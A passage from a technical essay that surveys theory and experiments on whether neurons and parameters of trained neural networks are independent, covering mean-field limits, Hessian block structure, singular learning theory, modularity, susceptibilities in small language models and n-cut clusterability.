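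The theorem of Sirignano and Spiliopoulos avoids this problem because it covers a fixed training time from a given starting distribution. In the limit, the data distribution and the starting distribution determine a single path for the collective state, so conditioning on that path has no effect.

### Independence given the history of the collective state

Dynamical mean-field theory describes that path for deep networks and gives the most literal version of independence given a training history. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) studies networks that train on all $P$ examples at once, in continuous time. The training history is therefore a summary of the collective state over time, and it doesn't include any neuron's initial weights or any order of the data.

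Let $h^\ell_\mu(t)$ be the list of total inputs to the $N$ neurons of layer $\ell$ when the network processes example $\mu$ at training time $t$. The network is

$$h^{\ell+1}_\mu = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,W^\ell \phi(h^\ell_\mu), \qquad f_\mu = \frac{1}{\gamma_0 N}\, w\cdot\phi(h^L_\mu),$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function and $f_\mu$ the output. All weights start as independent standard normal numbers. The constant $\gamma_0$ sets how strongly the features change, and letting it go to zero gives the lazy regime.

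Two similarity matrices summarize each layer:

$$\Phi^\ell_{\mu\alpha}(t,s) = \frac1N\,\phi(h^\ell_\mu(t))\cdot\phi(h^\ell_\alpha(s)), \qquad G^\ell_{\mu\alpha}(t,s) = \frac1N\, g^\ell_\mu(t)\cdot g^\ell_\alpha(s).$$

The activation matrix $\Phi$ compares the layer's activity on example $\mu$ at time $t$ with its activity on example $\alpha$ at time $s$. The gradient matrix $G$ does the same for $g$, which measures how much a small change in each neuron's input would change the output. With 10 examples and 100 time steps, each matrix is 1,000 by 1,000, however wide the layer is.

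The theory is simplest with one hidden layer. Let $\Delta_\alpha(s)$ be the error on example $\alpha$ at time $s$, $K_{\mu\alpha}$ the similarity of two input vectors, and $z$ a neuron's output weight. The equations of Bordelon and Pehlevan for a single neuron then reduce to

$$h_\mu(t) = u_\mu + \gamma_0\int_0^t \sum_\alpha \Delta_\alpha(s)\,K_{\mu\alpha}\,g_\alpha(s)\,ds, \qquad z(t) = r + \gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_\alpha \Delta_\alpha(s)\,\phi(h_\alpha(s))\,ds,$$

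with $g_\alpha = z\,\phi'(h_\alpha)$. The random starting values $u$ and $r$ belong to this neuron alone. Other neurons affect it only through the errors, so the necessary history is the path of the error on every training example.

Deeper networks require the full matrices. A neuron's initial weights are fixed, but the activity they multiply changes during training. Their contribution to the neuron's input is a sum of many independent terms, so it is nearly Gaussian. The covariance between its values at times $t$ and $s$ is $\Phi^{\ell-1}(t,s)$. The starting value $u$ therefore becomes a random function of time, and simulating it requires similarities between all pairs of times. The gradient signal from the next layer has covariance $G^{\ell+1}(t,s)$ for the same reason. Two further matrices correct for the forward and backward signals passing through the same initial weights.

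The matrices determine how each neuron behaves but are themselves determined by the neurons' average behaviour, so Bordelon and Pehlevan solve for both by iteration. They start from a guess for the matrices, simulate many single neurons independently, and average over those neurons to obtain new matrices. The sum over layers of $G^{\ell+1}\Phi^\ell$ gives the speed at which the outputs change, and therefore the errors. They repeat these steps until the matrices stop changing.

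The loop can be solved by hand for one hidden layer, one example with $K=1$ and $\phi$ equal to the identity. Define $\tau = \gamma_0\int \Delta\,ds$. The solution is

$$h = u\cosh\tau + r\sinh\tau, \qquad z = u\sinh\tau + r\cosh\tau, \qquad f = \frac{\sinh 2\tau}{\gamma_0},$$

and training stops when $f$ equals the target $y$. With $\gamma_0 = y = 1$, this gives $\tau \approx 0.44$. A single number now summarizes the entire history, and given that number, the neurons are independent draws. Before training, a neuron's input $h$ and output weight $z$ are unrelated, so the contributions $zh$ cancel and the output is zero. After training, $h$ and $z$ have a correlation of 0.71 within each neuron, so the contributions add up to the target. The neurons produce the right output together because the same errors have shaped all of them.

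The theory also has a counterpart to the jobs. Gradient descent changes the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer according to

$$W_{ji}(t) = W_{ji}(0) + \frac{\gamma_0}{\sqrt N}\int_0^t\sum_\alpha \Delta_\alpha(s)\,g_{j,\alpha}(s)\,\phi(h_{i,\alpha}(s))\,ds .$$

The learned part of a weight depends only on the shared errors and the histories of the two neurons the weight connects. At a width of 10,000, it is only about 1% of the size of the initial weight, but it still matters because the learned parts of a neuron's 10,000 incoming weights add up, whereas the initial parts mostly cancel. Even when the neurons are independent, two weights leading into the same neuron $j$ are dependent, because the formula for each contains that neuron's gradient history $g_j$.

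Bordelon and Pehlevan compared the predicted matrices with those of trained networks and found that the theory stays accurate where simpler approximations, such as keeping the features fixed, are inaccurate. They also found that convolutional networks of different widths, trained on CIFAR images with the same $\gamma_0$, had similar losses and similarity matrices throughout training. These results support the theory's account of the collective state, but the matrices are averages over neurons, so they do not show whether the neurons are independent.

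### Training neurons one at a time

Dmitry's experiment comes closer to testing the neurons themselves. He trained new neurons separately, each to fit the difference between the target and the output of a frozen network. The cloud of new neurons matched the cloud of the frozen network's neurons, but not when the frozen network was closer to the lazy regime.

The new neurons trained only against the final background, so the experiment does not test independence given the history. Training against the final background can give very different results from training against the full history. In the averaging example from the previous section, every neuron receives the push $y - m$. By the end of training $m = y$, so a new neuron that trains against the final background receives no push. If starting values are centred on 0 and $y = 3$, the original neurons end up centred on 3 and the new ones stay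 centred on 0. A new neuron that received the recorded path of $m$ would move as far as the original neurons did.

The final background is enough if where neurons end up after training doesn't depend on where they started. Suppose each neuron in the averaging example also has weight decay of strength $\lambda$ and its own random noise. Old and new neurons then settle around the same value, $(y-m)/\lambda$, wherever they began. The matching clouds suggest that Dmitry's network was near an equilibrium of this kind. To test the stronger claim, one could record the background at every training step and train new neurons against that recorded sequence.

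Even a perfect match would not show whether the original neurons were independent across runs, because a common cause that shifts all the neurons in a network cannot be detected from that network alone.

### What conditionally independent neurons can learn

The objection was about complex computations, and Vaintrob and Hänni prove a theorem about which functions such neurons can learn. The inputs are lists of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the number of layers is fixed. For a family of target functions, one for each $d$, they show that three statements are equivalent:

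- An infinitely wide Bayesian network learns the target to small error from a number of examples that is polynomial in $d$.
- A Bayesian network of polynomial width does the same.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target to small error.

An infinite layer of conditionally independent neurons can therefore learn anything that a network of moderate size can compute. This is not true of the lazy limit, which, as Vaintrob and Hänni point out, needs more than polynomially many examples to learn simple functions such as parity (whether the number of $-1$s in the input is odd or even), which small networks compute easily.

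The proof measures a target's complexity by how rarely random weights fit it. Suppose a network with weights drawn from the prior has error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability about $e^{-Ns}$. Vaintrob and Hänni call $s$, the negative log-probability per neuron, the reduced entropy. The three statements hold exactly when $s$ is polynomial in $d$.

To show that a small network implies a small $s$, they clone it. Take a network with $M$ neurons per layer and replace each neuron by $m$ copies. If the weight from neuron $a$ to neuron $b$ was $W_{ba}$, every copy of $a$ now connects to every copy of $b$ with weight $W_{ba}/\sqrt m$. In the wide network, which divides by $\sqrt{Mm}$, the input to each copy of $b$ is

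$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Mm}}\sum_a m\,\frac{W_{ba}}{\sqrt m}\,z_a = \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_a W_{ba}\,z_a ,$$

where $z_a$ is the activation of neuron $a$. This is exactly the input in the small network. The groups of copies are the jobs of the informal picture, since the weight between two neurons depends only on their groups.

The copies don't have to be exact. For each neuron, only about $d + M + 1$ combinations of weights have to be close to their targets, and the rest can stay random. This number stays bounded as the network widens. With $d = 20$ and $M = 10$, it is 31, even if each neuron has a million incoming weights.

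The opposite direction uses subsampling. Given the vacuum, neurons in the infinitely wide network are independent draws, so the average of $n$ of them differs from the full output by about $1/\sqrt n$. Large errors are exponentially rare, so $n$ only has to grow in proportion to $d$ to keep the error small on all $2^d$ possible inputs at once.

Hidden layers are harder, because what the network learned could be spread thinly over very many directions. Vaintrob and Hänni split the eigenvectors of each layer's activation matrix at an eigenvalue threshold $\lambda_0$. The eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so at most $1/\lambda_0$ of them exceed the threshold. They keep the activity along the eigenvectors above it and replace the rest with fresh noise from the prior, which changes the output by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_0}$. The resulting small network agrees closely with the infinitely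 wide one on every input.

The theorem has substantial restrictions. The activation function must be bounded, which excludes ReLU, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training algorithms reach the posterior or that their constants are realistic. The exponent in their bounds grows in proportion to the number of layers $L$. If a bound were $d^{2L}$, for example, a task with 100 inputs would require $10^{12}$ neurons at three layers and $10^{40}$ at ten. They prove that networks of polynomial width learn the same targets, but that proof does not need independence, and they do not prove that the neurons of those networks are close to independent.

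### Independent starting weights in deep networks

In some deep networks, independent starting weights leave the middle layers nearly useless. *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Pham, 2021) studies networks in which each neuron's input is an average over the previous layer, with the sum divided by $N$ where Bordelon and Pehlevan divide by $\sqrt N$. With 10,000 independent weights of mean 0 and variance 1, and activations of size 1, the inputs to different neurons have a standard deviation of only 0.01. As $N$ goes to infinity, all neurons in the layer receive the same input. In a layer far enough from both ends of the network, the gradient signals average out in the same way.

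Nguyen and Pham prove that in common architectures with at least four layers and constant initial biases, this makes all the weights of an intermediate layer move by the same deterministic amount, so the layer effectively has one trainable parameter. The weights are still independent, since each equals its own random starting value plus a constant, and the intermediate layers evolve independently of one another. But these layers form a bottleneck that generally prevents the network from approximating arbitrary functions, so independence doesn't show that a network has learned anything useful.

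Nguyen and Pham avoid the collapse by starting from weights correlated in a particular way, and they prove that such networks can reach the global optimum at any depth, under further assumptions about convergence. Dividing by $\sqrt N$ in the hidden layers also avoids the collapse. The inputs in the example above then have a spread of 1, so the neurons differ from the start even though their weights are independent.

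### Shared fluctuations at finite width

At finite width, the collective state varies from run to run, and this makes neurons dependent. An untrained network shows the effect exactly. Take $\phi$ to be the identity and a single input scaled so that the first-layer neurons have variance 1. Given the activation matrix of one layer, here a single number $\Phi$, the inputs to the neurons of the next layer are independent normal numbers with variance $\Phi$, at any width. But $\Phi$ itself is random. In a run where it happens to be large, all neurons in the next layer tend to have large inputs, positive or negative. The inputs of two neurons are thus uncorrelated, but their squares are correlated:

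| Width | Layer 2 | Layer 11 | Layer 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.239 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The correlation grows with depth because every layer inherits the fluctuation of the layer before it and adds its own. It is roughly the number of preceding layers divided by the width, as long as that ratio is small. Given $\Phi$ for the preceding layer, the correlation is zero.

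Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, extend this analysis to training. The similarity matrices vary between initializations by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. Part of this comes from each layer being a finite sample of neurons, and the rest comes from fluctuations elsewhere in the network, which spread through the layers and through the training errors. Call the variance of one neuron's contribution to a matrix entry $\kappa$, and let $\Sigma$ be $N$ times the variance of the whole entry. By the exchangeability formula from the previous section, the covariance between the contributions of two neurons is approximately

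$$\frac{\Sigma - \kappa}{N}.$$

Training can raise or lower the variation between initializations. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that feature learning can reduce the variance of the outputs in networks with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, strong feature learning can make the variance of the matrices grow greatly from layer to layer, although the matrices still vary less relative to their size. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, greater width and stronger feature learning both reduced the variance of the outputs. But finite width also changed the speed of training considerably, even after averaging over many networks. The corrections of order $1/N$ describe simple tasks well, but higher-order effects seem to matter for realistic tasks, so the formula above may be inaccurate for those tasks.

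Pham and Nguyen prove a related result for networks that average at every layer in *Limiting fluctuation and trajectorial stability of multilayer neural networks*. They write each trained weight as its value in the infinite-width limit plus a correction of order $1/\sqrt N$. The correction in any layer depends on the corrections in all the others, so layers that would evolve separately in the limit can affect one another at finite width. They also show that gradient descent gradually removes the leading variation of the output between runs if the loss converges fast enough. As in the averaging example, the neurons' contributions must then be negatively correlated.

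Neither Dmitry's clouds of neurons nor the output variances on CIFAR-10 measure dependence between neurons directly. One could measure it at realistic width with the formula above by training many copies of a network on the same data, estimating $\Sigma$ from the variation of a layer's average between copies, and estimating $\kappa$ from the variation of single neurons. With 1,000 copies, the sampling error in $\Sigma$ would be about 4.5%, which is small enough to detect a 10% departure from independent sampling, even though the correlation between any two neurons would be far too small to notice.

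### Functions that rest on a few neurons

Mean-field theory also assumes that no single neuron matters much. Suppose instead that every trained network contains exactly one neuron that detects a particular feature, and that it is equally likely to be any of the $N$ neurons. The correlation between any two neurons is then $-1/(N-1)$, which approaches zero as the network widens, so any fixed number of neurons become independent. But if all $N$ neurons were drawn independently, each with probability $1/N$ of being a detector, about 37% of networks would have no detector. With an average of 100 detectors per network, the chance of having none would be about $e^{-100}$. A researcher can therefore treat neurons as independent draws only if many of them share each function.

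The bounded activation function in Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem guarantees such sharing. The output is an average over $N$ neurons, each with an activation of at most 1. A single neuron would need an output weight of size $N$ to contribute 1 to the output, and such a weight has a prior probability of about $e^{-N^2/2}$. If $k$ neurons contribute equally, the probability is about $e^{-N^2/(2k)}$. The posterior only allows solutions with a prior probability of at least about $e^{-Ns}$, so $k$ must be at least $N/(2s)$, a fixed fraction of the layer.

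This limit does not apply to a ReLU neuron, because its activation can grow. The neuron can contribute an output of 1 if its activation and output weight are both of size $\sqrt N$. The probability of this is about $e^{-N}$, but the posterior can still include such neurons if $s$ exceeds 1. A single neuron in a very wide ReLU network can thus implement a whole function. Interpretability researchers have found neurons in vision models that seem to specialize in this way. A description of the typical neuron omits the neuron that implements such a function.

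## Independence between parameters given the training data

The theorems on wide networks describe typical neurons in a layer so large that no single neuron matters much. In a network of ordinary size, one can instead ask whether two particular parameters are independent under the posterior over weights given the training set. The answer depends on the shape of the loss around the trained solution.

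### Reading independence from the Hessian

Let $L(\theta)$ now be the average loss per example, $n$ the number of training examples and $\varphi$ the prior. The posterior is then proportional to $\varphi(\theta)\,e^{-nL(\theta)}$. At a minimum $\theta^*$ the loss has no slope, so for a small displacement $\delta = \theta - \theta^*$

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

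The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope along parameter $i$ changes as parameter $j$ moves. If the loss curves upwards in every direction and there is enough data to outweigh the prior, the posterior near the minimum $\theta^*$ is approximately Gaussian with covariance $(nH)^{-1}$. Other minima, such as those that result from swapping two neurons, have their own Gaussians.

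In the Gaussian density, parameters $i$ and $j$ appear together only in the factor $e^{-nH_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j}$. If $H_{ij}=0$, this factor equals 1, and fixing all the other parameters splits the density into a part with $\delta_i$ and a part with $\delta_j$. The two parameters are therefore conditionally independent given the rest. A Gaussian prior with independent weights adds only to the diagonal of $nH$, so it preserves the off-diagonal zeros.

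Conditional independence of this kind is weaker than it sounds. Take $n=1$ and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&2&1\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}3&-2&1\\-2&4&-2\\1&-2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Given $\delta_2$, the first and third parameters are independent, each with mean $-\delta_2/2$ and variance $1/2$. If $\delta_2$ is unknown, they are correlated, because both tend to be low when $\delta_2$ is high. Each then has variance $3/4$, and their covariance is $1/4$, so their correlation is $1/3$. More data shrinks the variances but doesn't change the correlation.

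The reverse also happens. If the matrix on the right were the Hessian, the one on the left would be the covariance. The first and third parameters would then be independent overall but have a correlation of $-1/3$ given the second.

Groups of parameters are independent outright if the Hessian is block-diagonal, meaning that every entry linking two different groups is zero. Its inverse then has the same block structure, so two groups cannot be dependent through a chain of intermediate parameters.

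### Blocks in measured Hessians

The Hessian of a model with 125 million parameters, such as the small version of GPT-2, has about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ entries, so researchers compute complete Hessians only for very small networks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, did so for a fully connected network with eight neurons. At each stage of training they examined, the Hessian had one block for each neuron's incoming weights, with large entries inside the blocks and much smaller ones outside them. *Adam-mini* (2024) reports that this block structure also persists during training in a small network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

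Zhang and colleagues compared convolutional networks with transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They grouped each network's parameters by role, such as the query weights of one attention layer, and estimated the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues within each group. Before training, the average distance between these distributions was about 0.1 in two convolutional networks, compared with 53 and 83 in the transformers BERT and GPT-2. The larger distances help explain why transformers train better with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. They are not evidence that the groups are independent, because the eigenvalues within a group do not measure the Hessian entries that link it to other groups.

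*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026) plots the entries themselves for individual modules of a transformer. In the query and key weights, which determine where the model attends, each block corresponds to one attention head. In most other modules, each block contains the incoming weights of one neuron. Zhang has not checked whether convolutional networks have this structure.

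Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, investigate what causes the blocks. They computed the Hessian of an untrained network with eight hidden neurons and 100 outputs on CIFAR-100, and found 108 blocks, one per neuron. With 500 outputs and artificial data, they found 508 blocks, which persisted until training converged.

Their explanation for the hidden layer is that random output weights cancel. For squared error, the block that links hidden neurons $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

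$$\Big(\sum_{c=1}^{C} v_{ci}\,v_{cj}\Big)\;\frac1n\sum_{k}\mathbf 1[\text{both neurons active on } x_k]\;x_kx_k^\top ,$$

where $v_{ci}$ is the weight from hidden neuron $i$ to output $c$, and $C$ is the number of outputs. For $i=j$, the first factor is a sum of squares and grows in proportion to $C$. For different neurons with independent random weights, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum grows only like $\sqrt C$. Dong and colleagues prove that the size of a linking block relative to a diagonal one falls like $1/\sqrt C$ in the hidden layer. With Gaussian inputs, squared error and 100 classes, their formulas give about 5 to 7%. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the ratio falls like $1/C$ in the output layer.

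This corrects Collobert's 2004 explanation. He found the blocks under cross-entropy but not under squared error, and attributed them to a factor $p(1-p)$ that vanishes as the predicted probability $p$ of the right answer approaches 1. Dong and colleagues point out that this factor also multiplies the diagonal blocks, and that Collobert studied only two classes. They do not claim that a large number of classes is the only cause.

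The theorem covers random starting weights, but the posterior depends on the Hessian at the trained weights, and training can undo the cancellation. Duplicate neurons, like the copies in Vaintrob and Hänni's construction, have the same input and output weights, so the Hessian block that links them is exactly as large as the diagonal blocks. The hidden layer in these experiments had only eight neurons, which left little room for duplicates.

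Entries between layers behave differently. Under cross-entropy, they start with a striped pattern that fades during training. Zhang also observed this in a four-layer network with 500 neurons per layer. In Zhang's approximate calculation for one hidden layer, these entries are proportional to the remaining excess loss.

That calculation cannot be exact for ReLU networks, because doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the network's output unchanged. This symmetry requires some curvature between layers. With one neuron, an input and target of 1, and positive weights $w$ and $v$, the loss is $\frac12(vw-1)^2$. At the minimum $v=w=1$, the excess loss is zero, but all four entries of the Hessian equal 1. The data determine only the product of the two weights, so a higher $w$ implies a lower $v$.

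### Small entries and strong dependence

The measured Hessians are only nearly block-diagonal, and small entries can add up. Consider a classifier with no inputs and a single bias for each of $C$ classes, trained on $a$ examples of each class. At the minimum every class has probability $1/C$, and

$$nH = a\,\big(I - \tfrac1C J\big),$$

where $J$ is the matrix of ones. With 100 classes, each off-diagonal entry is about 1% of a diagonal entry. But adding the same number to every bias leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the data do not determine the common level of the biases. In this direction, the 99 small entries in each row exactly cancel the diagonal entry. Under a standard normal prior, any two biases have correlation $a/(a+C)$, which is 0.5 with 100 examples per class and approaches 1 with more.

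The averaging example from the sections on wide networks has the opposite mismatch. If the output is the average of $N$ parameters and the loss is squared error, every entry of $nH$ equals $n/N^2$, so the matrix is as far from diagonal as possible. But the data constrain only the average, and the prior alone determines the distribution along the other $N-1$ directions.

| Model with standard normal prior | Off-diagonal entry relative to diagonal | Posterior correlation |
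|---|---|---|
| 100 class biases, 100 examples per class | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| 100 class biases, 10,000 examples per class | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| Average of 1,000 parameters, one million examples | 1 | −0.001 |

Bright blocks on a dark background in a plot of the Hessian therefore do not establish that the blocks are nearly independent. Checking this requires adding the prior's term to the Hessian and inverting the sum, and the directions in which the loss is flattest contribute most to the inverse.

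### Approximations that treat all weights as independent

The covariance matrix of a large network, like its Hessian, is too big to work with, so many Bayesian methods approximate the posterior as a product of separate distributions, one for each weight. Statisticians call this a mean-field approximation, although it does not involve the infinite-width limit.

In the three-parameter example, the usual way of fitting such a product gives each parameter a variance of $1/2$, which is its variance when the other two are known. The true variances are $3/4$, $1$ and $3/4$. The variance of a prediction can be further off. The approximation gives a variance of 1.5 for both $\delta_1-\delta_2+\delta_3$ and $\delta_1+\delta_2+\delta_3$, but the true variances are 5 and 1, so it can underestimate or overestimate the variance.

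Researchers disagree about how much the independence approximation matters in deep networks. Its defenders argue that depth can supply the correlations it leaves out. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by $v_1$ and $v_2$, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by $u$. Its output depends on the inputs through the coefficients $uv_1$ and $uv_2$. If all three weights are independent with mean 1 and variance 0.1, the two coefficients have a correlation of 0.48 because they share $u$. A deep network with independent weights can therefore express uncertainty that would require dependent weights in a shallow one.

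However, the fitting procedure may not find a good product distribution even if one exists. Even perfect predictions would not show that the weights are independent under the true posterior.

A common compromise keeps the dependence between parameters within each layer and drops it between layers. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) make this assumption in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* to obtain a manageable Hessian, and they also average activations and gradients separately. Zhang cites experiments on language models in which an optimizer that used only the curvature within layers did almost as well as one that used all the curvature. But an optimizer only has to find a good next step, whereas an approximate posterior must also be accurate in the flat directions, which barely affect that step.

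### When many directions leave the loss unchanged

The Gaussian approximation assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, but trained networks usually have directions in which it is flat. Bushnaq and colleagues describe several causes besides the rescaling of ReLU neurons. If the activations in a layer satisfy a linear equation on all the training data, shifting a next-layer neuron's incoming weights in proportion to the equation's coefficients doesn't change that neuron's output on the data. If two ReLU neurons are active on exactly the same examples, their incoming weights can also be mixed, as long as the next layer's weights change to compensate.

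The Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero along such a free direction, so $(nH)^{-1}$ does not exist. If the free directions form a flat plane, adding the prior solves the problem, as it did for the class biases. Adding the prior does not help when moving along one free direction means another is no longer free. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$, which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best solutions form a cross.

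At the centre of the cross, every second derivative is zero. With a standard normal prior, the two weights are therefore independent under the Gaussian approximation, each with a standard deviation of 1. Under the true posterior, $w_2$ given $w_1$ has variance $1/(1+2nw_1^2)$. With $n=10{,}000$ examples, the standard deviation of $w_2$ is 1 if $w_1=0$, about 0.58 if $w_1=0.01$, and 0.007 if $w_1=1$. The weights are uncorrelated but strongly dependent. A zero in the Hessian at the minimum guarantees conditional independence only if that second derivative is also zero wherever the posterior has appreciable probability.

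Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, has a measure that still works here. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at that minimum. Up to logarithmic factors, $V(\epsilon)$ scales as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$ for small $\epsilon$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Each bowl-shaped direction adds $1/2$ to $\lambda$ and a direction that is always free adds nothing, so $2\lambda$ is an effective number of parameters. For the cross, $V(\epsilon)$ is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon\,\log(1/\epsilon)$ when $\epsilon$ is small, so $\lambda=1/2$ and there is one effective parameter, although the Hessian has rank zero.

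The amount of data also affects which description is right. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the loss $c^2w^2+w^4$ with small $c$. The quadratic term dominates only when $w$ is smaller than $c$, where the loss is below about $c^4$. A posterior based on $n$ examples typically reaches losses of about $1/n$ above the minimum, so with $c=0.1$ the Gaussian approximation needs well over 10,000 examples. They therefore propose measuring the learning coefficient at a finite loss scale, so that it counts the parameters that matter at that precision.

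### Degeneracy and modules

Free directions might also give networks a reason to become modular. Suppose two modules have separate inputs and outputs and no connections between them. With squared error, their losses add, and for a prior with independent weights

$$p(\theta_1,\theta_2\mid\text{data}) \;\propto\; \varphi_1(\theta_1)\,e^{-nL_1(\theta_1)}\;\times\;\varphi_2(\theta_2)\,e^{-nL_2(\theta_2)} .$$

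If the weights between two modules stay at zero, one module's parameters are exactly independent of the other's, however irregular the loss is within each module.

Bushnaq and colleagues use this separation to argue that learning favours modular networks. Free directions in unconnected modules cannot interfere with each other, so they add up. Once activations in one module influence the other, moving along a free direction in the first may change the second's inputs, which can remove some of the freedom. More freedom means a lower $\lambda$ and a larger volume of good solutions. The posterior favours large volumes, so all else equal it should favour modular solutions.

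The paper acknowledges that all else may not be equal. Its argument holds the weights between modules fixed, so it doesn't count the free directions that involve changing those weights. Non-modular solutions may also far outnumber modular ones, or a task may have no good modular solution.

The independence requires separate outputs. If two modules add their results to produce a single output, the squared error $(M_1+M_2-y)^2$ contains the product $2M_1M_2$. An error in one module can then compensate for an error in the other, so their parameters become dependent even though no weight connects the modules.

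Bushnaq and colleagues also derive a rough measure of how strongly modules interact. At loss scale $\epsilon$, a connection of weight $w$ between $\sqrt\epsilon$ and 1 removes a share $1 - 2\log w/\log\epsilon$ of the freedom that a connection of weight 1 would remove. With $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, a weight of 0.001 has no effect and a weight of 0.03 has about half the effect of a weight of 1, so two weak connections can matter as much as one that is 30 times stronger. The n-cut score instead adds up the weights themselves. The formula assumes that different connections constrain the network independently, but Bushnaq and colleagues think this is unlikely to be exactly true.

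Modules may also correspond to directions in weight space that involve every weight in the network. In 2023, researchers looked for such directions in a small convolutional network. Each training image was the average of a handwritten digit and an abstract pattern that had the same label, so either one was enough to determine the label. The network trained only on these mixtures but learned both solutions. It was about 95% accurate on the mixtures and more than 50% accurate on digits alone and on patterns alone.

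For the main experiment, the researchers trained a version that was highly accurate on all three kinds of images and computed the leading Hessian eigenvectors separately for digits and for patterns. To damage one ability, they took one of its leading eigenvectors, removed any component along the leading eigenvectors of the other, and moved the weights in the resulting direction. The loss rose much more on the targeted images than on the others, whether they targeted digits or patterns.

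This is evidence that the network can lose the two abilities separately, at least along the directions tested. The extra training on pure digits and pure patterns may have sharpened the separation, although the researchers saw similar behaviour without it. The result is interesting because the directions correspond to different abilities. Independent directions alone would not be informative, because any Gaussian has independent coordinates along the eigenvectors of its covariance. In the three-parameter example, $\delta_1-\delta_3$ is independent of $\delta_1+\sqrt2\,\delta_2+\delta_3$, even though the first and third parameters appear in both.

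### Groups of components in language models

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply a local version of the posterior to a language model with 3 million parameters. The model has two layers of eight attention heads each and no other processing layers. They sample weight settings near the trained ones using noisy gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps the samples from drifting away.

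For each head $C$, they define $\phi_C$ as the increase in the overall loss when only that head's weights move. They then ask how the average of $\phi_C$ would respond to a small change in the training data, such as a little more computer code. This response is the susceptibility, and it equals, up to a constant factor in the definition,

$$\chi_C = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\; L' - L\big),$$

where $L'$ is the loss on the added kind of data. The covariance requires only samples from the original posterior, so nobody has to retrain the model. The average of $\phi_C$ is closely related to a local learning coefficient for that head alone, so the susceptibility indicates how the head's effective complexity would change with the data.

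They computed the response of every head to single tokens (words or parts of words), using 20,000 tokens from each data set, and looked for the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern is nearly uniform across heads and distinguishes tokens that start words from those that end them. It explains 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second.

The next pattern explains only 1.83% and 0.39%, but it separates the five heads that earlier experiments had identified as the induction circuit from the other heads, which respond in the opposite way. The induction circuit continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Some opposition is unavoidable because later patterns must be orthogonal to the nearly uniform first one. But eight heads can be split into two groups in 127 ways, so recovering a known circuit in both layers is unlikely to be chance. Baker and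 colleagues found the same correspondence in four separately trained models. A third pattern partly matches heads known to help with closing brackets.

Most of the variation is common to all heads, so these groups are not independent modules. The induction circuit stands out because its responses contrast with those of the other heads. The measure also gives little information about dependence between the weights of two heads, since $\phi_C$ holds every other head at its trained value. Baker and colleagues note that the samples are correlated and that the effect of the sampling settings is poorly understood.

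*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies the method to Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model. It reports clusters among 780,000 susceptibility vectors, with recognizable themes such as the starts of sentences, mathematics and code-like syntax. Each vector belongs to a token in its context, so the clusters group tokens in context to which the model responds similarly, rather than components of the model.

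Learning coefficients could provide a more direct test of whether two components interact. If the components' losses add, the coefficient for both together equals the sum of their separate coefficients. At the centre of the cross, each weight alone has a coefficient of 0 but the pair has $1/2$, which is more than the sum. For the ReLU neuron with loss $\frac12(vw-1)^2$, each weight alone has $1/2$ and so does the pair, which is less than the sum. A mismatch in either direction would therefore rule out independence between the components, but a match would not establish it. In the three-parameter example, the separate coefficients add up to the joint coefficient of $3/2$ even though all three parameters are correlated.

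## Whether trained weights form clusters

Researchers can look for clusters in a single set of trained weights, whereas measuring independence requires many training runs or many samples from the posterior. To find clusters, they treat the network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as connections, and search for groups of tightly connected neurons.

### The weight graph and n-cut

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan and five co-authors connect each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers by an edge whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. Input pixels and outputs count as neurons, and the graph omits biases. A neuron's degree is the total strength of its edges, and the volume of a group, $\mathrm{vol}(X)$, is the sum of its neurons' degrees. If the groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$ together contain every neuron, then

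$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)},$$

where $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the edges between group $X_i$ and the rest of the network. Each term is the share of a group's connection weight that leaves the group, so n-cut divided by $k$ is the average share.

Suppose four neurons feed four neurons in the next layer, and each of two groups contains two neurons from each layer. Weights are 1 within a group and 0.1 between groups. Every neuron then has degree $1+1+0.1+0.1=2.2$, so each group has volume 8.8. The eight edges between the groups have a total strength of 0.8, which gives

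$$\text{n-cut} = \frac{0.8}{8.8}+\frac{0.8}{8.8} = 0.18 .$$

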